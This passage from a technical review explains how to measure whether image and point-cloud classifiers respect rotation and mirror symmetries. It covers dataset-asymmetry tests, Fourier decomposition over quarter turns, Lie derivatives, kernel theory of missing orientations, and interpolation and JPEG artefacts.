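A low accuracy is weaker evidence than a high one, because the network may have missed the difference. In one artificial dataset, the points lay on two intertwined spirals, one above the other, and the transformation swapped the two heights. Every point had a single fixed height, so the data were fully canonicalised, but accuracy was only 50%. To notice that a point was at the wrong height, the network would have had to work out which spiral it belonged to, and this was too hard for a small network.

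### Mirrored photographs on Instagram

In *Visual Chirality* (2020), Lin, Sun and colleagues had already used a similar test. They mirrored 700,000 Instagram photographs of people left to right and trained a network to tell the mirrored copies from the originals. When they resized the photographs to fit the network, it classified 92% of the test images correctly. Some of this success came from traces of image processing that the network had also learned to recognise, rather than from the content of the pictures.

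Such traces arise when mirroring an image and then processing it gives a different result from processing it and then mirroring it. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into blocks starting from one corner, so any incomplete blocks fall along particular edges. Lin and colleagues found that the network often relied on areas near the corners. When they randomly cropped the photographs instead of resizing them, accuracy fell to 80%. It was 74% for a network trained on photographs without text. The remaining cues included which side of a shirt the buttons are on and how people hold guitars. Processing traces may still contribute to these lower figures, since Lin and colleagues show that random cropping doesn't remove the combined effect of JPEG compression and a digital camera's colour reconstruction.

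These percentages are on a different scale from those of Lawrence and colleagues. Lin and colleagues mirrored every picture in the second set, so a perfect score was possible. Choosing at random, with equal probability, whether to mirror each picture would have mirrored only half of them and limited accuracy to 75%. The best possible classifier's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions, and leaving half the pictures unmirrored halves that distance. For such a classifier, an accuracy of 80% on Lin and colleagues' scale therefore becomes 65% on Lawrence and colleagues' scale, and 74% becomes 62%. By this measure, Instagram photographs are biased towards one side, but much less strongly than MNIST digits are biased towards being upright.

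The networks were less accurate on Flickr photographs, at 55% to 59%. These figures give only a lower limit on the imbalance in Flickr photographs, because the networks had trained on Instagram pictures of people and may have missed cues in other kinds of scenes.

The test measures asymmetry in the collection, which can differ from asymmetry in an object. A left hand differs in shape from its mirror image, but left and right hands are about equally common in photographs, so mirroring hardly changes the distribution of hands. The collection can also be asymmetric for a symmetrical object if people always photograph it from the same side.

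### Whether orientation predicts the label

The classifier test ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish a harmless convention in how the data was stored from an orientation that helps a model predict the label. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a second, task-dependent measure. They pass each input through a small equivariant network with random, untrained weights. Its output turns with the input, so it indicates the input's orientation. A second network then tries to predict the label from this output alone.

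The baseline comes from repeating the procedure on randomly rotated inputs, whose orientation no longer carries information about the label. The measure is the baseline error divided by the error on the original inputs. For tasks scored by accuracy, it is the accuracy on the original inputs divided by the baseline accuracy. A value of 1 means that orientation did not help, and values above 1 mean that it did.

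For three molecular properties in QM9, the measure was between 1.02 and 1.05, although the molecules are strongly aligned. For ModelNet40 it was 1.41. The second network identified the class of 12.5% of the objects from orientation alone, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. Both accuracies are low, but the difference shows that the curators' alignment contains some information about the class. This could happen, for example, if they aligned long objects differently from tall ones. Training on rotated copies removes that information, which may be why such training can lower accuracy on the original test set.

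An orientation can therefore be user-defined and still predict the label. Lawrence and colleagues created an extreme case with QM7b, a set of 7,211 molecules. The task was to predict each molecule's dipole moment, a vector that describes the imbalance of its electric charge. They rotated every molecule so that this vector lay along the z axis, and the measure rose from 1.03 to about 3.5. A model could do well on the aligned test set by always predicting that direction, but a test with rotated molecules would reveal this.

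The second measure worked poorly on MNIST. Quarter turns allow only four orientation readings, and a network given only the reading can assign just one digit to each. With ten equally common digits, it could be right at most 40% of the time, even if orientation were perfectly informative about four of them. For infinite groups, the reading can instead be so detailed that it identifies the individual object, and the second network may then memorise labels. The measure is best suited to comparing tasks, and Lawrence and colleagues have not established a threshold above which orientation matters.

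### Hypothesis tests for symmetry

*Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) approaches the same problem with significance tests of the hypothesis that all versions in each orbit are equally likely. The tests also compare the data with a randomly transformed copy, but they use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, instead of a trained classifier. From these scores they compute the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero if an input from the data and one from the copy are, on average, about as similar as two inputs from the same set.

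Even symmetric data will show some discrepancy by chance. To find out how much, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy replace every observation with a uniformly random member of its own orbit, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. If the distribution is symmetric, the original dataset should look like one of these random datasets. With 99 random datasets, the chance under symmetry that the original has the largest discrepancy is 1 in 100, so the p-value in that case is 0.01. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy prove that their p-values are exact for finite samples, whereas the accuracy from the classifier test has no such guarantee. They applied their tests to satellite measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and to simulated particle collisions.

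A p-value does not measure how uneven the data are. In a collection as large as QM9, a very slight preference for one orientation could give a tiny p-value, while the classifier's accuracy would stay close to 50%. The classifier test is more useful to a tester who wants to know how unusual the transformed inputs will be, because that requires the size of the imbalance. The kernel also has to suit the data, and Lawrence and colleagues point out that Chiu and Bloem-Reddy provide no kernel for materials that takes chemical information into account. The classifier test needs no kernel, but the tester still has to choose a network.

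Chiu and Bloem-Reddy have a separate test for the symmetry of the labelling rule. If the rule is invariant, knowing which version of an input occurred should not help predict the label once its orbit is known. In principle, a tester could therefore use data alone to check whether a transformation preserves labels. But the test needs data containing several versions of similar objects. In fully canonicalised data, the orbit already determines the version, so the version adds no information and the test can't detect a violation even if the true rule has no symmetry.

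A related test has the same limitation. Christie and Aston (2022), in *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance*, assume a limit on how quickly the correct output can change between similar inputs. They transform an input, find the nearest neighbour of the result in the dataset, and check whether the two outputs differ by more than the limit and random noise would allow. Too many such differences are evidence against the symmetry. They correctly found this way that handwritten 3s are not symmetric under mirroring. But if the dataset contains only upright photographs, the nearest neighbour of an upside-down cup may be a very different picture, and the limit is then too loose to rule out any label.

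## What representation theory shows about a model that saw only part of an orbit

A classifier trained mostly on upright photographs may fail on sideways ones, upside-down ones, or both. Representation theory, the part of mathematics that describes groups using matrices, lets a tester tell these failures apart. It also helps explain why a network trained on one class in every orientation can still fail on orientations of another class that were missing from its training data.

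### Quarter turns as matrices

The list v = (v₀, v₁, v₂, v₃) gives a classifier's confidence in the correct label for one photograph rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees before the test begins reorders the list to (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₀). Multiplying v by the matrix P has the same effect, where P has the rows 0 1 0 0, 0 0 1 0, 0 0 0 1 and 1 0 0 0.

Multiplying by P twice moves every number two places, as a half turn would, and multiplying four times restores the original list. The matrices P, P², P³ and I (the identity matrix, which changes nothing) therefore combine as the four rotations do. For example, a 270-degree turn followed by a 180-degree turn is the same as a 90-degree turn, and P² · P³ = P⁵ = P. A representation of a group is a rule ρ that assigns a matrix to each transformation so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h) for any two transformations g and h. A group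 can have many representations. The quarter turns also have one with 2-by-2 matrices, which rotate points in a plane.

A network's features need not form a representation in this sense, although machine-learning papers often call them its "representation". Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four artificial neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction and not at all to directions more than 90 degrees away. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, inputs at 0 and 90 degrees activate different neurons, and the dot product of their feature lists (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 0. If both inputs turn by 45 degrees, each activates two neurons, one of which they share, and the dot product becomes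 0.5. Rotating the feature space would not change the dot product, so no such rotation could have produced the new features.

A list of outputs over a whole orbit avoids this problem. Turning the input only reorders the list, however the network works inside.

### Averaging over the group

Let A be the average of the four matrices, ¼(I + P + P² + P³). Every entry of A is ¼, so A replaces each number in a list with the list's mean. For example, if the classifier's confidences are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, A changes all four to 0.5. Applying A again changes nothing, so A² = A. A matrix with this property is a projection.

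The same method works for any finite group. Averaging a function f over the group gives a new function,

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G,

where |G| is the number of transformations. Replacing x with another member of its orbit only changes the order of the terms, so f̄ is invariant. If f was invariant already, all the terms are equal and f̄ is the same as f. Averaging therefore keeps the invariant part of a function and removes the rest. For rotations by any angle, an integral over the Haar measure replaces the sum. (Engineers can also average a classifier's outputs at test time to repair it.)

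In the example, averaging removes 0.4, −0.2, 0 and −0.2. These numbers sum to zero, and the mean of their squares is the variance of the four confidences, 0.06. An invariant classifier's confidences would have zero variance on every orbit.

### Splitting the remainder into frequencies

The removed part splits further into patterns that do not mix when the photograph turns. For quarter turns there are four patterns, including the constant one. They are written using i, the square root of −1, because multiplying a number by i four times gives back the original number, just as four quarter turns give back the original photograph.

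| Frequency | Pattern at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees | Component in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, i, −1, −i | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1, −i, −1, i | 0.1 |

Shifting the frequency-1 pattern by one place gives i, −1, −i, 1, which is the original pattern multiplied by i. In general, a quarter turn multiplies the pattern with frequency k by iᵏ. The multiples of each pattern therefore form a one-dimensional representation, which is called irreducible because it cannot be split any further.

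Each component is the mean of the four confidences after each is multiplied by the matching entry of the component's pattern, with i and −i swapped. For frequency 2 this is ¼(0.9 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2. For frequency 1 it is ¼(0.9 − 0.3i − 0.5 + 0.3i) = 0.1, where the terms with i cancel because the confidences at 90 and 270 degrees are equal.

Multiplying each pattern by its component and adding the results gives back the original list. Frequency 2 contributes 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which is the difference between the upright or inverted versions and the sideways ones. Frequencies 1 and 3 together contribute 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0, the difference between upright and inverted. (If the two sideways versions had different confidences, that difference would also appear in frequencies 1 and 3.)

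The squared components at the non-zero frequencies add up to the variance, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Frequency 2 contributes 0.04, so two thirds of the variation comes from the sideways photographs.

A single accuracy figure does not contain this information. A second classifier with confidences of 0.85, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.5 has the same mean and almost the same variance, but its frequency-2 component is zero, and all its variation is between upright and inverted photographs. An engineer might therefore add sideways photographs to the first classifier's training data and upside-down ones to the second's.

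With only four orientations, a tester could learn as much from the four confidences as from their frequency components. The components are more useful for combining results from many pictures, especially pictures with no natural upright. Suppose a classifier recognises one aerial photograph only at 0 and 180 degrees and another only at 90 and 270. Its accuracy is 50% at each of the four angles, so a table of accuracy by angle makes it look invariant. If its confidence is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the frequency-2 component is 0.5 for one photograph and −0.5 for the other. Both squares are 0.25, so their average shows that the classifier is not invariant. The squared size of a component also doesn't depend on which orientation the tester starts from.

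Larger groups have more components, and when a group contains transformations whose order matters, at least one of its irreducible representations needs matrices larger than 1 by 1. For example, the group of eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections has four irreducible representations that use single numbers and one that uses 2-by-2 matrices.

### Measuring the effect of a tiny rotation

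Rotations by any angle have infinitely many frequencies, and a tester would need outputs at many angles to estimate them. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measured how fast a model's output begins to change. Let gₜ be a rotation by a small angle t. For an output that should stay the same, the Lie derivative is the limit of

[f(gₜx) − f(x)] / t

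as t shrinks to zero. If the output should turn with the input, gₜ⁻¹f(gₜx) replaces f(gₜx), which means turning the output back before comparing. For example, if rotating a photograph by 0.1 degrees lowers a classifier's confidence from 0.900 to 0.894, the rate of change is about −0.06 per degree.

If the Lie derivative is zero at every possible input, the function is invariant under all rotations, because tiny steps can reach any angle and no step changes the output. A derivative of zero on upright photographs alone does not prove this invariance. Suppose a model's confidence after a photograph is rotated by θ is 0.5 + 0.4 cos θ. The curve is flat at θ = 0, so the Lie derivative at the upright photograph is zero, but confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the photograph is upside down. Gruver and colleagues therefore describe the derivative as only a proxy for equivariance under large transformations.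 They score a model by its local equivariance error, which is the squared length of the derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over a set of images.

They calculated this score for 410 pretrained image classifiers of the time. These included convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the picture, and vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and learn how much information to pass between them. More accurate models tended to have lower errors under translation, rotation and shearing. Although convolution is meant to make a network equivariant under translation, convolutional networks did no better on this measure than vision transformers of the same accuracy.

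Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid turns into a false, coarser pattern. Similarly, a fast wagon wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second. In a network, aliasing can occur when a layer reduces the resolution of its features. If the photograph then shifts, the false pattern moves by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction. Layers that keep the same resolution can also cause aliasing. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which puts sharp corners into smooth waves, creating detail too fine for the grid.

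The chain rule of calculus can be used to calculate how much each layer contributed to the error. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from reducing the resolution and from nonlinear steps such as setting negative numbers to zero. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from cutting the image into patches. For one convolutional network, the layers' shares were almost the same under rotation and scaling as under translation, as expected if aliasing were the common cause. Filtering out fine detail before reducing the resolution lowered the error, but larger models, more training data and better training methods could lower it more.

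In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) measured equivariance layer by layer and found more of it in the intermediate features of convolutional networks than in those of vision transformers. Two networks can therefore have similarly stable outputs even if their intermediate features are not equally equivariant.

In the 2022 results, errors were also higher on new images than on training images, and higher still on medical pictures of tissue and retinas, which look quite unlike ImageNet's photographs. However, a large vision transformer misclassified only 1.14% of test digits after further training on MNIST digits rotated by random angles, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for networks with built-in rotation symmetry. In that experiment, though, every class appeared at all angles during training.

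### What happens when one class lacks an orientation

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) examines whether a network that has seen some classes in all orientations can recognise other classes in orientations it has not seen them in. The paper gives the example of a child, who can turn a toy over and see it from every side but sees most furniture only the right way up.

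Perin and Deny made rotated copies of each MNIST digit at equally spaced angles and removed the upright copies of one class, such as the 5s, from the training data. The other nine classes kept all their orientations. If a network had learned from those classes that rotation does not change the label, it should recognise an upright 5. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the experiment with each digit as the incomplete class.

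With eight orientations, all three networks were much less accurate on the missing orientation than on new images in familiar orientations. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data did not help. Using more orientations helped, and with enough of them the networks succeeded. But adding orientations also made the task easier, because the training orientation nearest the missing one is 45 degrees away with eight orientations and only 10 degrees away with 36.

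### The kernel theory

Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory of infinitely wide networks. Under certain assumptions about the starting weights, training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a label by combining the training labels according to how similar the inputs are. The kernel, which measures this similarity, depends only on the network's architecture and does not change during training.

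Their simplest case has two classes with one orbit each. Suppose one orbit contains N pictures of a cup, labelled +1, and the other contains N pictures of a bell, labelled −1. Arrange the pictures in a circle so that cups and bells alternate, and let K be the Gram matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of pictures. Assume similarity depends only on how many places apart two pictures are. Each row of K is then the row above it shifted by one place.

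A matrix of this kind multiplies each frequency pattern by a number, its eigenvalue λₖ. There are now 2N frequencies, because the circle has 2N pictures. The labels, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, form the fastest-alternating pattern, which has frequency N.

This makes it easy to predict the label of a missing picture. A standard formula for kernel regression gives the error on a left-out point as the matching entry of K⁻¹y, where y is the list of all the labels, divided by the matching diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Since y is the pattern with frequency N, K⁻¹y is simply y/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all equal to the mean of the inverse eigenvalues. The size of the error, which Perin and Deny call the spectral error, is therefore

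ε = (1/λ_N) / (mean of 1/λₖ over all frequencies).

The predicted value is the true label multiplied by 1 − ε, so its sign is right if ε is below 1 and wrong if ε is above 1.

As an example, suppose there are only two orientations, upright and upside down, and the training data contain both versions of a bell but only the upright version of a cup. Each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself. The correct prediction for the upside-down cup is +1. The table gives the model's prediction for three choices of the other similarities.

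| Similarity of each cup to each bell | Similarity of an object's two versions | Spectral error | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the top row, the eigenvalues for frequencies 0 to 3 are 2.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Their inverses are about 0.45, 1.25, 5 and 1.25, which average 1.99. The spectral error is 5/1.99, or 2.51, so the network labels the upside-down cup "bell". The prediction is just above zero when cups and bells are made less alike, and clearly positive when the two versions of each object are made more alike.

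In Perin and Deny's theory, a network can generalise to a missing orientation if the classes are distinct enough and the versions within each orbit are close enough together, as measured by the kernel. Distinct classes raise λ_N, which makes the numerator small, and dense orbits make the denominator large.

Training on the upside-down bell does not help the model classify the upside-down cup. In the top row it makes the result worse. The same calculation gives −1.51 with the upside-down bell in the training data and −0.6 without it. Kernel regression treats the upside-down bell as one more picture with the label "bell", and the upside-down cup resembles that picture. A person might instead learn from the bell that turning an object over does not change its name.

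### How well the theory fits real networks

The orbits of real digits do not alternate as evenly as the formula requires. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarities to give the matrix the required form, a step they say has no justification in advance. The results support the averaging for most of the networks they tried. For pairs of digits with eight orientations each, the formula closely followed the exact kernel error and roughly matched the errors of trained networks of ordinary width.

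For a fully connected network, both conditions could also be expressed simply in terms of pixels. The numerator depended on the distance between the average pictures of the two orbits, and the denominator on how close the pictures in an orbit were to their own average. Perin and Deny then extended the method to ten classes with 13 original digits in each. As the number of orientations grew, the predicted accuracy rose much as a trained network's did. Neither showed the sudden jump one might expect if the network had discovered the symmetry.

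The theory also covers networks with a built-in symmetry. Some convolutional networks average their features over all positions in the last layer, so they give the same output for every translated version of a picture (if shifts wrap around at the edges). The kernel is then also the same for every version, so some eigenvalues are zero, their inverses are infinite, and the spectral error is zero. Such a network correctly classifies translations that were missing from its training data.

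Averaging over positions guarantees nothing for rotations, but this type of network made remarkably small errors on rotated digits. The formula also fitted it less well. Perin and Deny suggest that the network uses similarities between small parts of the rotated pictures. That would agree with Lawrence and colleagues' finding that small parts of objects appear in more orientations than whole objects do. The small errors mean that a network without built-in rotation symmetry can sometimes fill a gap in an orbit.

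The theory's main weakness is that it assumes infinite width. An infinitely wide network's kernel is fixed before training starts, whereas a real network's features change as it learns. Perin and Deny cite evidence that a real network's kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes over the data. They do not rule out that a network could learn the symmetry if it were deeper, started from other weights or trained on a larger dataset such as ImageNet. Their own evidence from trained networks comes from small greyscale images of digits.

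In one respect, their experiments tested a milder gap than ordinary training data has. They removed only one orientation of one class. A collection with only upright cups lacks three of the four quarter turns, and most other objects in it are probably upright too.

Bruintjes and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on six MNIST digits, either upright or turned by random quarter turns. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because these digits have rotational symmetries or resemble other digits when turned. Although the rotated task required invariance, training on it mainly affected the final features, which became more equivariant. It hardly changed the early and middle layers, which already had some rotation equivariance after training on upright digits.

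Giving a classifier a mechanism for the transformation can improve its accuracy on cases missing from training. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) describes an object classifier with an operator that shifts its features when the picture shifts. Accuracy remained high on most combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts that were absent from training, even when the network had to learn the operator from data. Accuracy on these combinations fell quickly without the operator.

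### Transformers that extend rotations beyond the training range

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result for point clouds, which describe an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. One experiment trained small transformers on ModelNet10, a collection with ten kinds of object, using rotations of less than 90 degrees. When tested on rotations between 90 and 180 degrees, the transformers remained largely accurate and approximately invariant.

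This is because of the attention step, which calculates a score for each pair of points and uses it to set how much information passes between them. The score for points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points. Rotating the whole object doesn't change these dot products, so the scores are the same at every angle, including angles absent from training.

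The trained networks did not need to reach this exact form. They only needed to preserve the differences between the scores for the same point, because attention depends only on those differences. In the trained transformers, the attention patterns barely changed when new objects rotated. The networks handled translation differently, by concentrating attention on one point and subtracting its position from the others, leaving only relative positions.

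The transformers needed few transformed copies to learn translation, rotation or scaling alone, but more to learn combinations of them. Transformations that distort angles were harder still. If a model f were exactly invariant under a rotation R and a translation T, it would need no extra copies to learn their combination, because f(TRx) = f(Rx) = f(x). But learned invariance is only approximate, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that small errors may add up when transformations combine. The space of combinations is also larger, so the same number of copies covers it more thinly.

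These findings conflict less with the kernel theory than they seem to. Perin and Deny removed an orientation from only one class, whereas Santos-Escriche and colleagues limited the angle in the same way for all classes. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also gave their transformers coordinates, from which attention can compute quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. The vision transformer that Perin and Deny trained on pixels failed on the missing orientation. Together, the studies suggest that a network can extend a symmetry beyond its training data if its architecture already has a simple way to express that symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues used models with about 51,000 parameters and did not test images, so their results do not show that large image models can do the same.

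### Whether invariance passes from one class to another

A network that learns an invariance on some classes may not apply it to others, so covering a few classes well may not be enough to make the network invariant on all of them. *A hierarchical framework for object recognition*, a 2014 paper, claimed that translation invariance learned for one class does not carry over to others in deep networks. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues studied the question in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), using datasets where a few classes have many examples and most have few. They looked at changes that affect all classes alike, such as lighting or background. Networks were much less invariant to these changes on the small classes, even with training methods that compensate for the imbalance. Generating additional variations for the small classes reduced the problem.

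An average can therefore hide poor invariance on rare classes, just as it can hide failures on rare orientations. A tester can check for this by measuring consistency separately for each class.

Invariance can still carry over to new classes when the original training data include the relevant transformations. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) tested this by training networks on artificial images of one set of objects, with controlled transformations, and then adapting them to another set. Performance on the new task depended more on whether the networks had already learned the invariances it required than on the number of training images, the architecture or the relationship between the old and new classes. Networks originally trained with other transformations did not acquire those invariances.

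In *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), all the models, including one trained without rotated copies, were almost invariant to quarter turns of aerial photographs from classes they had not seen in training. Aerial photographs have no fixed upright, so the training classes probably already showed roads, roofs and fields in many directions. The result therefore shows that invariance can extend to new classes, but not that it can do so when the training classes appear in only one orientation.

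Training examples of one object can also make up for orientations missing from another. *An Exploratory Study into using Machine-Learning for Fast Step-by-step Emulation* (2026) used a network called Erwin to imitate simulations of blood-clot removal. Erwin failed on a new rotation of the data unless the training set contained a very similar one. But it performed well after training with rotations over a range of only 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees). No blood vessel appeared in every direction, but the vessels had different shapes, so together they covered all directions. This fits the kernel theory's emphasis on similar training examples, although the task was to predict physical changes rather than classify.

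Invariance may also fail to carry over from one kind of picture to another. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (April 2026) tested whether models that process both images and text could match pictures with rotated copies. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised 55% of the true matches among photographs but 14.5% among sketches. These figures measure matching rather than classification accuracy, but they are a reason to test sketches separately, even if a model handles rotated photographs well.

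## How a transformation is applied to a digital image

By definition, applying a transformation g to a picture x gives exactly one new picture gx, but for digital photographs this holds only for some transformations. A digital photograph has colour values at the points of a square grid, and most rotations move those points between grid points or outside the frame. The software must then estimate some values, discard others and fill the gaps. If a classifier fails on the result, the cause may be the new orientation or one of these side effects.

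### Exact transformations

Quarter turns of a square picture are exact, because they only move pixels. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, write an anticlockwise quarter turn of an n-by-n grid as

(x, y) → (y, n − 1 − x)

where x is the column and y the row, both counted from 0 at the top left. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the top-right pixel (223, 0) moves to (0, 0), the top-left corner. Mirroring and half turns are exact even for rectangular pictures, but a quarter turn swaps a rectangle's width and height, so a tester has to crop it to a square first.

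A network built to be invariant under quarter turns can still respond differently to an exactly turned picture. Many networks contain layers that summarise small blocks of pixels. In a picture 5 pixels wide, a layer that takes blocks of 2 pixels and moves 2 pixels at a time never uses the last column. After a quarter turn, it ignores a different edge of the scene. Edixhoven and colleagues show that such a network stays exactly symmetric only if, in every layer, the input width minus the block width is a multiple of the step. They trained a supposedly invariant network that used blocks of 3 pixels and steps of 2 to tell a picture from its turned copy. It succeeded with pictures 32 pixels wide, which break this rule, but not with pictures 33 pixels wide, which satisfy it. Because this flaw is in the classifier, a symmetry test should report it.

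### The steps of a 30-degree rotation

The software starts by working out where each point goes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use the standard rotation matrix, which sends a point (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

With θ = 30 degrees, a pixel 10 places right of the centre lands 8.66 places right and 5 places up, where the grid has no pixel. Programs therefore usually apply the reverse rotation to each pixel of the new picture to find where its colour should come from. For example, the new pixel at (1, 2), one place right of the centre and two places up, takes its colour from (1.87, 1.23) in the old picture.

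The old picture has no value there either, so the software has to interpolate. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, at (2, 1), which makes straight edges jagged. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels and gives closer ones more weight, here 0.67 for (2, 1), 0.20 for (2, 2), 0.10 for (1, 1) and 0.03 for (1, 2). Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen pixels. Averaging blurs fine detail.

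Interpolation can blur an image permanently. Suppose we use bilinear interpolation to shift a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by half a pixel. Every new pixel is the average of one black and one white pixel, so the whole picture turns grey, and shifting it back doesn't restore the stripes. Interpolated transformations therefore break the rules of a group action. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees and then by −30 degrees does not return the original, and two rotations of 15 degrees blur it more than one of 30.

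The last step deals with the border. When a square picture rotates by 30 degrees inside a fixed frame, about 15% of it falls outside at the corners, and empty triangles with the same total area appear inside. The software can fill them with black or with a reflection of the nearby picture. It can also enlarge the frame to keep the whole picture, but this leaves even larger empty areas.

Cropping avoids empty areas. The largest upright square that fits inside a square picture rotated by 30° has sides 0.73 times as long as the original's (1/(cos 30° + sin 30°)). It keeps 54% of the area, and enlarging it to the original size makes everything look 1.37 times bigger. *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) points out that this zoom depends on the angle. A test that compares angles therefore also compares object sizes.

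### How large the side effects are

Suppose a classifier recognises an upright cup but outputs "bell" after a 30-degree rotation. The tilt may be the cause, but so may side effects of the rotation. If the software fills the empty corners with black, they may look like the dark backgrounds in the classifier's training photographs of bells. If it fills them by reflection, part of the handle may appear twice. The rotation may also have blurred away the printed pattern that made the cup easy to recognise, or moved a corner containing the handle out of the frame. A tester can't tell which of these caused the error from the output alone.

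Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect of the filling on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. A network trained on pictures moved in this way, with black filling, correctly classified 91% of randomly moved test pictures with black filling and 88% with reflection. The gap was larger for worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every transformation tried, which was 60% with black filling and 41% with reflection. A network trained with reflection had a worst-case accuracy of 41% with black filling and 54% with reflection. The angles, shifts and labels were the same in each comparison, so the unfamiliar filling must have caused the difference.

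To test whether lost content explained the errors, researchers also put each photograph on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these pictures. For ImageNet, worst-case accuracy under rotation was 24% on the canvas, compared with 45% in the usual cropped setting. Rotation evidently causes errors even when no content is lost. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping, because the networks were also trained on different pictures. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports results only for the cropped version, on the grounds that the two versions give similar results. The gap of 21 percentage points on ImageNet is a reason not to assume this.

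The most detailed figures on interpolation come from *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* by Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), who rotated CIFAR-10's test images in one-degree steps using three interpolation methods. The table gives average accuracy over all angles.

| Training pictures | Unrotated test pictures | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
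| Not rotated | 94.0% | 35.1% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Rotated, nearest neighbour | 85.5% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| Some rotated, all three methods | 92.4% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Hardest of ten rotations, bilinear | 69.3% | 61.7% | 68.5% | 68.0% |

The network that trained without rotations lost more than 50 percentage points with every interpolation method. Blur can't be the main cause, because the loss was largest with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which doesn't average pixels. The method matters more, relative to the total loss, once a network has learned to handle rotation. The network in the second row lost 5 points with the interpolation it had trained on and almost 10 with bilinear. Training with all three methods nearly removed the differences between them.

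Worst-case accuracy again varied more. One network combined the features of four quarter-turned copies of each picture, which made it invariant under quarter turns but not other rotations. Its worst-case accuracy was 3% with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 28% with bicubic. A worst-case figure for rotation therefore means little unless the tester also reports the interpolation method.

On handwritten digits the effect can be much smaller. *Equivariant Wavelets* (2021) found that bilinear rotation weakens fine detail, but switching to more accurate Lanczos interpolation raised its classifier's average accuracy by only about 0.1%. The effect also depends on the training data. *Harmformer* (2024) points out that a network trained on upright digits is trained only on sharp pictures, so rotated test digits differ from its training data in sharpness as well as orientation. In the standard rotated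 version of MNIST, by contrast, both the training and the test digits contain interpolation errors.

### Traces of JPEG compression

Rotating a JPEG photograph can leave a trace that people don't notice, as mirroring did with the Instagram photographs. The 8-by-8-pixel compression blocks form a faint grid that rotates with the picture. A photograph taken with a tilted camera still has an upright grid, because the camera compresses the picture after taking it.

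Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, found that networks can use the JPEG grid to estimate how far software has rotated a photograph. He trained them on rotated photographs with the empty corners cropped away. One network's average error was 2.84 degrees, but it rose to 24.45 degrees when he saved the rotated test pictures once more as JPEGs, which put a new upright grid over the old one.

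To confirm the cause, Woehrer tested the same network on rotated pictures of random noise, which have no right way up. The grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so 11% of random guesses would fall within 5 degrees of its angle. For the network's estimates, the figure was 13% when the noise had no grid and 96% when strong compression had produced one. He also added a grid to photographs at an angle 20 degrees away from the content's angle. The estimates of the two networks he tested this way matched the grid for 97% of the pictures, but were still in the correct quadrant for about 90%. The networks apparently used the content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle.

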